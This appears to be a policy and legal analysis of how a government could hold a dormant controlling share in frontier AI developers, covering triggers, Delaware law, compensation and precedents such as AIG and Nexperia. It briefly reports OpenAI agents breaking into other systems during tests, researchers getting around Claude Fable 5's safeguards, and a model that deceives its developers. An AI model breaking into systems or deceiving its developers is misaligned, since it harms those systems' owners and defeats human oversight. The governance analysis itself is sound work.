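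Both state laws regulate a company's conduct. They give officials information and the power to seek fines, but no shares, votes or board seats. That information could still be used to establish whether a trigger had been met, which would be cheaper than building a separate reporting system.

The greatest weakness of an incident trigger is that it takes effect only after something has gone wrong. It works if a limited accident gives warning of a worse one, as the OpenAI break-in may have done, but not if the first serious incident is irreversible.

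### A breach of a safety commitment

A transfer of control could be triggered when an AI company breaks one of its safety commitments. This can happen before any harm occurs, and the company knows the terms because it agreed to them, as with a loan covenant. But unlike a borrower, who needs the lender's agreement to change a covenant, an AI company can usually rewrite its own safety policies.

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped an earlier commitment to slow or stop development unilaterally if the company could not show that the risks were under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange in which the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticized this change and Dario Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Amodei argues more broadly that a careful developer has much more influence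 over the industry if it stays at the frontier. On that view, pausing alone could leave the lead to less careful rivals.

If the old promise had been the trigger for a dormant state share, Anthropic could have disabled the share by editing a policy document. The company would therefore have to be barred from changing such promises without the state's consent, as with British golden shares. Some of the promises would then become outdated. For example, a promise based on a test that every new model passes is useless, and the company would need a quick way to replace it, subject to the determiner's approval.

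A trigger based on broken promises would also discourage companies from making them, because each promise would add to the risk of losing control of the company. A developer that promised little could hardly be in breach, so the law would have to set a minimum list of commitments for every frontier AI developer.

A company may also fail to notice a breach. Anthropic's August report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens use of a model, in this case for dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. An auditor might have found the gap, but Khan warns that the annual audits OpenAI proposes would check whether a company had followed its own framework, not whether its public reports were complete.

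Most covenant breaches in the loan studies led to no important change, and many breaches of safety rules would probably be minor too. A trigger could exclude minor breaches by covering only serious ones that the company failed to correct within, say, 30 days of a written warning. This would also make it easier to prove that the trigger had been met, because the state could point to a dated warning and a missed deadline.

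### An official declaration

An official can consider test results, incidents, classified intelligence and the company's behaviour together, and can act on a danger that nobody foresaw. The company cannot directly delay the declaration, but it can withhold information the official would need to make it.

Two proposals in the US Congress show what such officials might be able to do. Neither had become law by 4 December 2026, when Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared them.

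| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Main blocking power | The company needs approval before it releases an advanced model | The government can block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Source of information | Government evaluations | Evaluations, including by government staff placed inside companies |
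| Transfer of shares or votes | None | None |

Approval before release is a form of standing veto, but it may come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into other systems during internal tests, and a rule that covered only public releases would not have stopped them. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators could more easily notice such a problem, although most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

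Under either bill, the same directors and shareholders would remain in charge after a model was blocked. Such an order is easier to reverse than a change of control and takes less power from the owners, so a government would need to explain why blocking the model was not enough before using a dormant share.

Developers disagree about how much power the evaluator should have. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments", and the company could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic published a framework in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed tests, according to Khan.

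Khan points out that OpenAI's version would work only as well as CAISI can keep up with new models. Any declaration with a deadline has a similar limit. If the responsible office loses its power when it misses the deadline, its staffing budget partly determines whether the trigger can ever occur.

### How often a trigger would be wrong

Even a good test can produce many false alarms when real danger is rare. Suppose a state tests each frontier AI developer once a year, and a danger that would justify a transfer of control is present in 5% of the tests. If the test catches 80% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, about 54% of its flags will be false alarms.

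Out of 1,000 tests, 50 involve a real danger. The test catches 40 of these and misses 10. It also flags 5% of the 950 safe cases, or 47.5 on average. The state therefore takes control in 87.5 cases, and about 46% of these transfers are justified. With four developers, a transfer would happen roughly once every three years.

The share of transfers that would be justified depends heavily on how common danger is. It would be about 14% if danger were present in 1% of tests, and 80% if it were present in 20%. The true rate is unknown, so nobody can tell in advance how much to trust the test.

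A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If the state takes control only when both tests find a danger, and their errors are independent, 32 of the 50 dangerous cases and about 2.4 of the safe ones lead to a transfer, so 93% of transfers are justified. Requiring both tests prevents about 45 unjustified transfers but misses 18 dangers instead of 10. This is worthwhile only if a missed danger is less than about 5.6 times as bad as an unjustified transfer, so it probably isn't worthwhile if a missed danger could kill thousands of people.

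Keeping the two tests' errors independent is also hard, because both evaluators might use the same flawed benchmark or rely on the same company data. If the second test repeated half of the first test's false alarms, only 57% of transfers would be justified.

A graduated response works better because it uses the time between the first warning and the final decision. The first positive test leads only to a temporary hold, during which the company may not release or expand the model. Investigators with full access then examine the model. Suppose they confirm 95% of the real dangers that reach them and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms.

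| Rule, per 1,000 tests | Justified transfers | Unjustified transfers | Dangers missed | Share of transfers justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 40 | 47.5 | 10 | 46% |
| Two independent tests | 32 | 2.4 | 18 | 93% |
| Two tests that share half of their false alarms | 32 | 23.8 | 18 | 57% |
| Temporary hold, then full investigation | 38 | 2.4 | 12 | 94% |

Compared with a single test, the last rule avoids the same 45 unjustified transfers but misses only 2 more dangers. Leaving aside the harm done by the holds, it is worthwhile unless a missed danger is more than about 22 times as bad as an unjustified transfer. However, 47.5 of the 87.5 holds would fall on companies that had done nothing dangerous. A hold of a few weeks is still much easier to undo than a new board, provided that it contains the danger while the investigators work. The figures also assume that investigators with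 full access are much more accurate than the original test. METR's difficulty in interpreting evidence at Anthropic gives some reason to doubt this.

### Automatic triggers and official discretion

The case for an automatic trigger is that people make better rules before a crisis than during one. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall to a level fixed in advance, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. With an automatic trigger, investors can read the rule before they buy shares in an AI company. Officials can't waive it for a political ally or threaten to use it against a critic, and a government that depends on the company's products can't quietly choose not to act.

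Stock exchanges halt trading based on prices that everyone can see, and the halts are usually short. No comparable number measures the danger of an AI model, and a transfer of control is much harder to undo than a trading halt. Companies would also learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, as banks can with an accounting ratio. A rule written in advance can miss an unexpected kind of failure, as the terms of Credit Suisse's bonds arguably did.

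Discretion works better for unforeseen events, but it relies on officials who may be slow, badly informed or under political pressure. It also makes a golden share more worrying to investors, who can't predict when a future government will use it. In the EU, the requirement for precise criteria would also count against wide discretion.

An automatic trigger is easier to justify for a temporary hold and an inspection than for a transfer of control, because a mistake does less harm and speed matters more. A transfer of votes or board seats could then require a written decision by a named official, based on the investigators' findings, that a court could review quickly. The criteria could combine several kinds of evidence, such as a capability above a set level together with a serious breach that the company had failed to correct.

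The rule would also need to cover cases where the official does not decide before the hold expires. If the hold lapsed, as under OpenAI's proposal, a delay in the official's office could allow a dangerous model to be released. If the state took control by default, more than half of those transfers would be mistakes, on the figures above. A single short extension, with the decision passing to a second official named in advance, would limit both risks.

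## How a state could lawfully acquire a dormant control right, and at what price

A control right agreed in advance is worth arranging only if officials would otherwise handle a crisis badly with their existing powers. In 2026 the US government twice used existing powers against Anthropic, under laws that Congress had not passed with AI developers in mind.

### Improvised pressure on Anthropic

The first dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026). On 3 March the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that keeps a supplier's products out of government systems.

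Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company under the first. She found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the second statute. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary from a technology trade group, explains that the majority looked at what Anthropic did and considered its motives irrelevant. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for deliberate, deceptive sabotage. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk merely for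 enforcing contract terms the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

The second dispute moved much faster. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few cybersecurity partners. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic staff, from both models. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites an unnamed source who said the company had 90 minutes to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

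The government acted because Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several older and weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the order on 30 June.

Amazon, which supplied the evidence, had mixed interests because it owned part of Anthropic but also sold rival models. In *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) quotes Chris Wysopal, a security executive, who complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials reached their decision. Another analyst expected such orders to make developers hesitate before releasing models and to drive foreign customers towards local ones. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues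 that the important question was which institutions could delay or restrict a model. Nobody had settled this, so officials, intelligence agencies and cloud companies worked it out as they went.

A dormant state share would settle some of this beforehand. The company would know which event gives the state power, who decides whether it has occurred and how to appeal. Anthropic asked for a "durable, transparent process" after the June dispute, but it wanted regulation that applied to every developer and did not suggest giving the state a share.

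### Whether existing powers are enough

The June order also supports the opposite conclusion, because the government cut off worldwide access to a leading model in an evening and needed no shares to do so. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The Cairo Review expects officials to keep combining export controls, contracts, security rules and early access to models, with a formal takeover only as a last resort. An executive order of 2 June already created a voluntary 30-day process for the government to examine models before release.

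This reply is strong where the danger comes from releasing a model, but weaker where the danger is inside the company. The June order applied to foreign nationals, so American staff could lawfully have kept using and improving the models. An export order also cannot replace managers who conceal an accident, or make a company spend more on guarding its models. A new regulatory law could do some of this without changing who controls the board, and may be the better answer if Congress is willing to pass it.

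A dormant share also would not prevent another improvised order. The state would still have its other powers, and US law makes it hard for a government to promise never to use them. In the 1980s, regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing rivals, and Congress later abolished it. In United States v. Winstar (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking that promise. The banks could claim damages but could not stop Congress from changing the law. A promise to use the share before other powers might therefore be worth some money to Anthropic's investors, but it would not guarantee them a predictable procedure.

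### Three routes to a share

| Route | What the state needs | What the company receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary grant | The company's agreement | Whatever it can negotiate, such as clearer rules on releases | The company can refuse, and its rivals may not join |
| Condition of a contract or licence | Something the company wants | The contract or licence | The agency may have no authority to ask for a share |
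| Statute | A majority in Congress and the president's signature | Possibly nothing | Owners may claim compensation |

A voluntary grant is the simplest route if the company believes the share will make the government more predictable. But a developer acting alone would carry a burden its competitors did not, and the company that most needs watching could be the least likely to volunteer.

The government obtained its rights in U.S. Steel and Intel by the second route, in exchange for an approval and grants, respectively. It has less to offer a rich AI developer. Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand before its public offering, according to Mowshowitz, and federal agencies had already been told to stop buying from it. Permission to release or export models would be worth more, but an agency can attach only the conditions Congress allows to that permission. Since 1945, Congress has also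 barred agencies from acquiring a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically authorizes it. A share that gave officials control of a board might fall under that ban.

A statute would avoid the question of whether the government has authority to acquire the control right, and it could cover every frontier AI developer. The president could not do the same by order. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized the seizure. But a uniform statute would fit some companies badly. Google develops its Gemini models inside a much larger business, so a share that controlled the parent company's board would also control Google's search engine. For such a company, the law would have to require a separate AI subsidiary.

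### What Delaware law allows

Delaware's company law allows a dormant share. Section 151(a) lets a share's votes depend on facts outside the charter, as long as the charter clearly explains how those facts affect the votes. It expressly counts "a determination or action by any person or body" as such a fact, so a charter could create a share that has no votes until a named federal official issues a written finding. Section 141(d) lets a charter give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and give those directors more than one vote each.

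Section 122(18) offers a simpler way to create a veto. In February 2024 a Delaware judge struck down much of an agreement that required the investment bank Moelis & Company to get its founder's approval for a long list of decisions. The judge held that limits this broad on the board belonged in the charter. The legislature responded that summer by allowing a company to make such agreements with current or prospective stockholders. The company can promise not to take certain actions, or to take them only with someone's consent, in return for whatever minimum payment its board approves.

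A board could therefore give the state a dormant veto by contract, without a shareholder vote, as long as the contract did not contradict the charter. A right to elect directors would still have to be in the charter. The veto is easier to create but more limited. Once triggered, it could stop a company from releasing a model, but could not make the company do anything else.

Directors would still owe duties to the company and its shareholders when they signed. Delaware courts usually defer to directors who are informed, independent and acting in good faith. The courts apply closer scrutiny to deals that transfer control from dispersed shareholders to a single holder, because the shareholders lose the chance to be paid for control later. In Paramount v. QVC (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court required directors in such deals to seek the best value reasonably available.

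That precedent would probably matter less at Anthropic, where public shareholders have never had control to sell. Its directors must also balance profit against a public purpose, and the law protects an informed and disinterested decision about that balance as long as some person of sound judgment would approve it. A board that gave up control for nothing, under threat of an unlawful order, would be harder to defend.

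### Adding the share after a company lists

A dormant share is easiest to create before a company sells stock to the public. Anthropic passed that point on 19 November 2026, when it became publicly traded (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, does not let a company disparately reduce the voting rights of its existing public shareholders, for example by issuing new super-voting stock. The New York Stock Exchange has a similar policy. A company may list with unequal voting rights, because investors can see the terms before they buy. Anthropic's founders received their special share just before the offering was completed, so issuing it did not break the rule.

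Nasdaq might object to a new share that could one day elect most of the board. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some rules on independent directors but not from Nasdaq's policy on voting rights. Anthropic could argue that the new share would take little from public shareholders, because its prospectus warns, as Lichtenberg notes, that ordinary shareholders' votes will generally not affect the outcome of any matter. Nasdaq says it interprets the policy flexibly, so Anthropic could ask for a ruling before issuing the share. U.S. Steel did not have this problem, because Nippon Steel had bought all its public shares.

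A contractual veto would be less likely to break the exchange's rule, because it doesn't change anyone's voting rights. A federal statute could override that rule.

### Takings and conditions

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. There is no taking if a company issues a share voluntarily, but a statute that forced it to issue one might be a taking. Courts could analyse such a statute in two ways.

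If a court saw the law as seizing property, the government would owe compensation however good its reasons. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court applied this approach to a rule that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. If the court instead saw the law as regulation, it would weigh the owners' loss, their reasonable expectations when they invested and the character of the government's action. This test, from Penn Central (1978), usually favours the government.

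A dormant share looks like regulation before the trigger, because it takes no money and blocks no decision, but much more like seizure afterwards, when officials would choose who runs the business. Investors who bought after the law passed would have weaker expectations than those who bought before it, although the Supreme Court held in Palazzolo v. Rhode Island (2001) that buying with notice of a rule does not by itself defeat a takings claim.

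Congress could try to avoid the problem by making the share a condition of a licence to release frontier models. Supreme Court precedent on such conditions is mixed. In 1984 the court allowed the government to require data from pesticide makers, including trade secrets, in exchange for permission to sell their products. In Horne, the government argued that growers had likewise accepted the raisin rule in exchange for being able to sell raisins. The court disagreed, holding that ordinary trade in a harmless food is not a special government benefit, and distinguished the 1984 case because it concerned hazardous products.

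An AI model that could help someone make a weapon is more like a pesticide than a raisin, because it is dangerous. But the pesticide makers gave up information about the hazard, while an AI developer would give up potential control of its whole business. In disputes over building permits, the Supreme Court requires a condition to be closely connected to the harm and roughly proportional to it. Courts have not settled whether that test applies to other licences. If it did, a temporary right tied to a serious danger would be much more likely to pass than a permanent share that also protected jobs or a company's headquarters, as the golden share in U.S. Steel does.

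### AIG

The US government has taken voting control of large companies before, but those companies urgently needed money. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer close to bankruptcy. In return, AIG issued preferred shares with almost 80% of the votes to a trust for the benefit of the US Treasury.

Starr International, a large AIG shareholder led by the insurer's former chief executive, sued the government. In Starr v. United States, a judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had authority to lend the money but not to demand ownership in exchange, even though AIG's board had voted for the deal. He awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would probably have received nothing. In 2017 an appeals court set aside the finding of illegality. It held that Starr had no right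 to sue because the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to pursue it.

The case therefore left the deal's legality unsettled, but it makes two features of a dormant share look more important. First, as with bail-in, the comparison with bankruptcy would not help a government that took control of a solvent company. Second, if the claim belongs to the company, the board decides whether to sue. Directors chosen by the state could decide not to sue the state, so a fairly designed share would leave that decision to the directors they replaced.

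### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Congress prepared better for the failure of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies it had chartered to support the mortgage market. A law of July 2008 created a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), and let it take control of either company as conservator on any of several listed grounds, including the consent of the company's board. The law protected directors who consented in good faith and gave a company 30 days to challenge the takeover in court. FHFA took control of both companies that September, with the consent of their boards.

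The Treasury then promised up to $100 billion to each company. In return, it received senior preferred shares with a 10% dividend, vetoes over decisions such as issuing new shares or paying other dividends, and warrants to buy 79.9% of each company's ordinary shares for almost nothing at any time until September 2028. The warrants gave the state a claim to majority ownership that it could leave unused for 20 years.

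In 2012 the Treasury and FHFA replaced the 10% dividend with one that took nearly all of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's profits. FHFA signed on the companies' behalf, so two federal agencies set the new dividend between themselves. By 2019 the companies had paid the Treasury about $300 billion and received roughly $190 billion from it.

Shareholders challenged the change and mostly lost. In Collins v. Yellen (2021), the Supreme Court held that the 2008 law let FHFA act in its own interests and the public's, even if this was bad for shareholders, and stopped courts from interfering while it used its powers as conservator. The court also held that Congress had violated the Constitution by letting the president dismiss FHFA's single director only for cause, but this did not void the 2012 agreement. In a separate case in 2023, a jury awarded shareholders about $612 million because the change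 had broken an implied promise in their share contracts.

Congress had given FHFA clear authority, so the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac survived in court. But nothing in the arrangement stopped the state from improving its own terms after taking control, and both companies were still in conservatorship more than 16 years later. A dormant state share would need a firm end date and a ban on changing the price after the trigger. Collins v. Yellen also limits how independent the decision-maker can be, because Congress could not give the decision to a single agency head whom the president cannot remove at will.

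### A draft share, and whose consent it needs

The following draft uses a deliberately narrow trigger and borrows from these precedents.

| Term | Draft provision |
|---|---|
| Holder | The secretary of commerce, by office; the share cannot be sold or transferred |
| Trigger | A model has a dangerous capability above a set level, and the company has not corrected a serious safety breach within 30 days of a written warning |
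| Determiner | Outside investigators establish the facts, the secretary makes a written decision, and a court can review it within 14 days |
| Powers gained | Before the trigger, access to safety information and a veto over changes to the share; afterwards, the right to elect and remove directors with a majority of the board's votes |
| Price and duration | A fee agreed at the start and no claim on profits; control ends after six months, and the share lapses after ten years unless both sides renew it |

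The directors in office before the trigger would keep the right to sue over the takeover, with the company paying for the suit. The state could not use its votes to change the price, extend its control or issue itself more shares.

Suppose Anthropic wanted to issue this share. Its board has seven seats, of which the trust fills four and the founders three. The state could gain a majority by adding eight directors, or one director with eight votes. The single director would be simpler, and could stay off the board until the trigger occurred.

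Either method requires a charter amendment, which the board must propose and holders of a majority of the votes must approve. Cooley's *Description of Capital Stock*, a law firm's sample wording for prospectuses, explains that Delaware law also gives a class of shares its own vote in some cases, such as on an amendment that harms the special rights of that class.

| Whose consent | Why it matters | Could they block the share? |
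|---|---|---|
| The board | It must propose the amendment | Yes; directors chosen by the trust can be a majority |
| The founders | They have 50.1% of the general vote, and their three seats would lose influence | Yes |
| The trust | Its right to choose a majority of the board would no longer hold after the trigger | Yes, unless the founders and employees can overrule it |
| Employees | Their shares vote on limited matters, which may include protections for the trust | Possibly |
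| Public shareholders | They have at most 49.9% of the general vote | Probably not |
| Amazon, Google and other partners | Their shares vote only where the law requires | Probably not by voting, though their contracts may give them other rights |

Public investors probably could not block the share, because Delaware courts do not usually treat the dilution of a class's influence as harm to its special rights. The trust, however, would have to agree to a share that outranks it in the kind of emergency for which Anthropic created the trust. The trustees might accept if they thought the state could do things they could not, such as protect the company from a foreign attack, but they might also conclude that government control would endanger the mission.

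The trust could instead keep its share and sign a contract to vote it as the state directs after a trigger. This would avoid the eight extra votes but might still require other people's consent. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing exempted one existing voting agreement from its definition of a transfer of the trust's share. That suggests a new agreement could count as a restricted transfer.

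### What control would cost

Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner, so half of the company would have cost about $483 billion. Judging by its charitable fund's stake, Anthropic has about 16.9 billion shares. At the later offering price of $83, they were worth roughly $1.4 trillion, so half would have cost about $700 billion.

For half a trillion dollars, the government would get a valuable asset, mainly a share of Anthropic's profits, which it could sell later. But it would not control the company, because the founders and the trust would still choose the whole board.

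A control-only share avoids that purchase, but it may still reduce the value of the other shares. Investors would consider how likely the state was to take control and how much the company would lose if it did. At the June valuation, the expected loss in billions of dollars would be as follows.

| Chance that the state takes control | Company loses 10% of its value | Company loses 30% | Company loses 60% |
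|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| 5% | 4.8 | 14.5 | 29.0 |
| 20% | 19.3 | 57.9 | 115.8 |

Even the largest of these figures is less than a quarter of the price of half the company. The figures include only losses caused by state control. If an accident would have destroyed 30% of the company's value anyway, that loss is not a cost of the share.

The comparison should also include the losses investors already fear from improvised orders. If they see a 10% chance of an intervention that costs the company 20% of its value, their expected loss is $19.3 billion. If the share halved that chance, it would save them about $9.7 billion, which would more than offset a 5% chance of the company losing 10% of its value, but not a 5% chance of it losing 30%. The saving depends on investors believing that the government would follow the agreed procedure, and the events of 2026 give them reason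 to doubt that it would.

### Compensation fixed in advance or set by a court

An upfront fee could compensate shareholders for the risk of a takeover. The parties would still have to decide whether to pay shareholders anything more if one happens.

Guaranteeing shareholders the price from before the trigger could insure them against the company's own mistakes. Suppose the shares trade at $83, fall to $50 when the public learns of an accident, and fall to $45 after the state takes over. The guarantee would cost $38 a share, or about $640 billion in total, although state control caused only $5 of the fall, or about $85 billion. The larger payment would reward investors in a dangerous company and might deter the government from acting.

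A court would try to isolate the $5. American courts have some experience with temporary takeovers, mostly from the 1940s. The government seized the Pewee Coal Company's mine for several months in 1943 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court later upheld an award of $2,241.26 for the operating loss caused by a wage increase the government had ordered. In Kimball Laundry v. United States (1949), the Court held that the owners of a laundry the army had taken over could claim for lost customers as well as rent. An AI developer could lose far more in six months if its researchers left or a competitor overtook it, and a judge would struggle to separate those losses from the effects of the accident.

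Court proceedings also take years, as the AIG shareholders found. With a fixed amount, investors can price the risk when they buy, and officials know what a takeover will cost. But nobody can choose the right amount ten years ahead. If it is too low, the state can take control cheaply, and if it is too high, officials may hesitate in a real emergency.

Combining the two methods would reduce these problems. The state could pay shareholders 0.01% of the pre-trigger share price for each day of control and let them sue for any further loss. At $83 a share, 180 days would cost about $1.49 a share, or $25 billion in all. In the example, shareholders could sue for the remaining $3.51. Congress would have to fund the daily payments in advance, because federal officials generally cannot promise money that it has not appropriated. The court awards would not need a new appropriation, because a permanent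 federal fund pays most judgments against the government.

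## What a controlling vote would give the state, and what would restrain its use

A dormant share would give the state votes, which it could use only to choose directors. To control an AI model, the state would also need managers who carry out the board's decisions, staff who understand the systems, the files that contain the model, and the computers that run it. An AI developer owns only some of these.

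### The split at Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese electronics group Wingtech, shows how far control of a board can reach. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister froze the company's assets and operations for a year. The next day Nexperia's general counsel and other executives petitioned the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, according to Caixin (2025). The court suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as executive director that day and placed Wingtech's stake under a trustee. On 7 October, after a hearing, it confirmed the suspension, appointed an independent director with a casting vote and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator.

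The one-day change of control at Nexperia's head office did not extend to its factories. Before the dispute, about 70% of the company's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). On 18 October the Chinese unit told its employees to obey only local managers, according to Caixin's *Nexperia's China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025). Head office stopped paying Chinese staff and cut off their access to its systems. It later accused the unit of misusing the company seal and operating unauthorized bank accounts, Caixin reports.

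The Chinese unit then looked for new suppliers of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, and had largely rebuilt its supply chain by September 2026. A Chinese court also froze up to 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets in a case brought by Wingtech (AsiaOne's *Chinese court freezes $381m of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026)). Although the Dutch authorities had won the legal contest over the board, the board had lost control of much of the business.

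### From votes to computers

Frontier AI developers don't depend on a factory in Dongguan, but they have other links that could break.

| Link | What the state could command at once | What would take time | What could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | A majority of the board's votes | Finding a qualified candidate | The other directors |
| Managers | Dismissal of the chief executive | Finding a successor who knows the company | Senior executives |
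| Staff | Orders, and removal of access to systems | Winning their cooperation | Almost anyone |
| Model weights | An order to stop training, release or copying | Finding every copy | A copy, in under an hour |
| Rented computing power | Capacity already under contract, while the company pays | Replacing a supplier | Suppliers with a right to cancel |

At Anthropic, the draft share would give the state's one director eight votes and the seven other directors one each. Delaware law counts a quorum by votes when directors have unequal votes, so the other seven could not prevent a meeting by staying away. The state's director would still have to give whatever notice of a meeting the company's bylaws required, because a board can act without a meeting only if every director consents. The director would also owe legal duties to the company, and so could not follow a minister's orders without regard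 to the company's interests.

**Managers.** The board could dismiss a chief executive quickly, but finding a replacement is harder, particularly where the business is identified with its founder. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks to the company.

Employees can defeat a decision by threatening to leave together, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. A government with a controlling vote would have little defence against this. California, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The government could offer people money to stay for six months, but many researchers at these companies are already rich, so the offer might not persuade them.

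**Model weights.** The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which someone with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in about 27 minutes. The board could order staff to lock the original, but a vote can't recover a copy that someone has already taken. But the state might protect the weights better than the company could. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep determined foreign states from stealing weights.

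**Computing power.** Cloud companies own the data centres and chips that Anthropic's models run on (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If a state takeover drove customers away, Anthropic would still have to pay these companies much of what it owes them. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

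Some suppliers could leave too. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX, which also develops AI models, about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the agreed computing capacity. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 (Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*). SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers. If a six-month takeover began after those periods and SpaceX gave notice on the first day, Anthropic would lose the capacity halfway through. An amended prospectus lists $213.8 billion in another class of commitments, which either depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals or can be terminated (Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*).

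The government might be able to stop suppliers from leaving by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers disagree about how far this would work for AI. Any such power would come from the act rather than the share.

How much of the chain the state needs to control depends on what it wants to do. To stop a model, it needs a few engineers with the right access, or a cloud company willing to switch off the machines. To find out why a model deceives its developers and repair it, the state needs the researchers who built it and a lot of computing power. The premise that whoever controls the board controls the AI is therefore roughly true for stopping a model, but much weaker for anything that requires skilled people to keep working.

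### What a company could do before the trigger

A company that expected the state to take control would have time to prepare. It could train its riskiest models in an affiliate that the share didn't cover, or license them to a foreign partner. It could run fewer tests, or delay writing up the results. It could sign contracts that let customers and suppliers leave if the state took over, promise executives large payments if they were dismissed, or borrow against its models so that a lender could seize them.

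Contract terms can block much of this. The share could cover every company under common control and bind anyone who acquires a model above a set capability. Anthropic's trust is already entitled to notice before some such transfers, but a state would need a veto because notice alone would not stop them.

Slow disclosure needs a different remedy. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a government-run AI project, recommends that technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. The size of that set amount affects how often teams report. In 2025 OpenAI's safety framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, those rules would have required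 six, three and two rounds of testing respectively.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the threshold for reporting a capability to be well below the threshold for stopping work, so that a sudden jump past both is less likely. Staff could raise safety concerns through a protected channel, and a representative could speak for them to keep them anonymous. This channel is probably the best protection against managers who avoid writing things down, because it doesn't rely on their reports.

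A company could use the draft share's 30-day correction period to move its models instead of fixing the breach, because it would know from the written warning that a takeover may follow. The Dutch government dealt with this risk by freezing Nexperia first. Its order barred the company's 30 entities from adjusting their assets, intellectual property, business or personnel for a year, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order*.

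A year-long standstill would ruin an AI developer, because AI developers change their models and teams constantly. A narrower standstill could run from the date of the warning until the company corrected the breach or the state made its decision. It would prohibit transfers of models, new contracts that penalize a change of control, and unusual payments to executives, but allow normal sales, hiring and safety repairs.

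The state would also need the company's records. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) suggests escrow, in which a neutral party holds safety documents or essential parts of a model's infrastructure and releases them on agreed conditions. Escrow suits documents better than weights, because each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft.

None of these terms would stop the founders from resigning and starting again elsewhere. They could not lawfully take the weights, but they would take their knowledge, and investors might well fund them.

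### Political favour and financial interest

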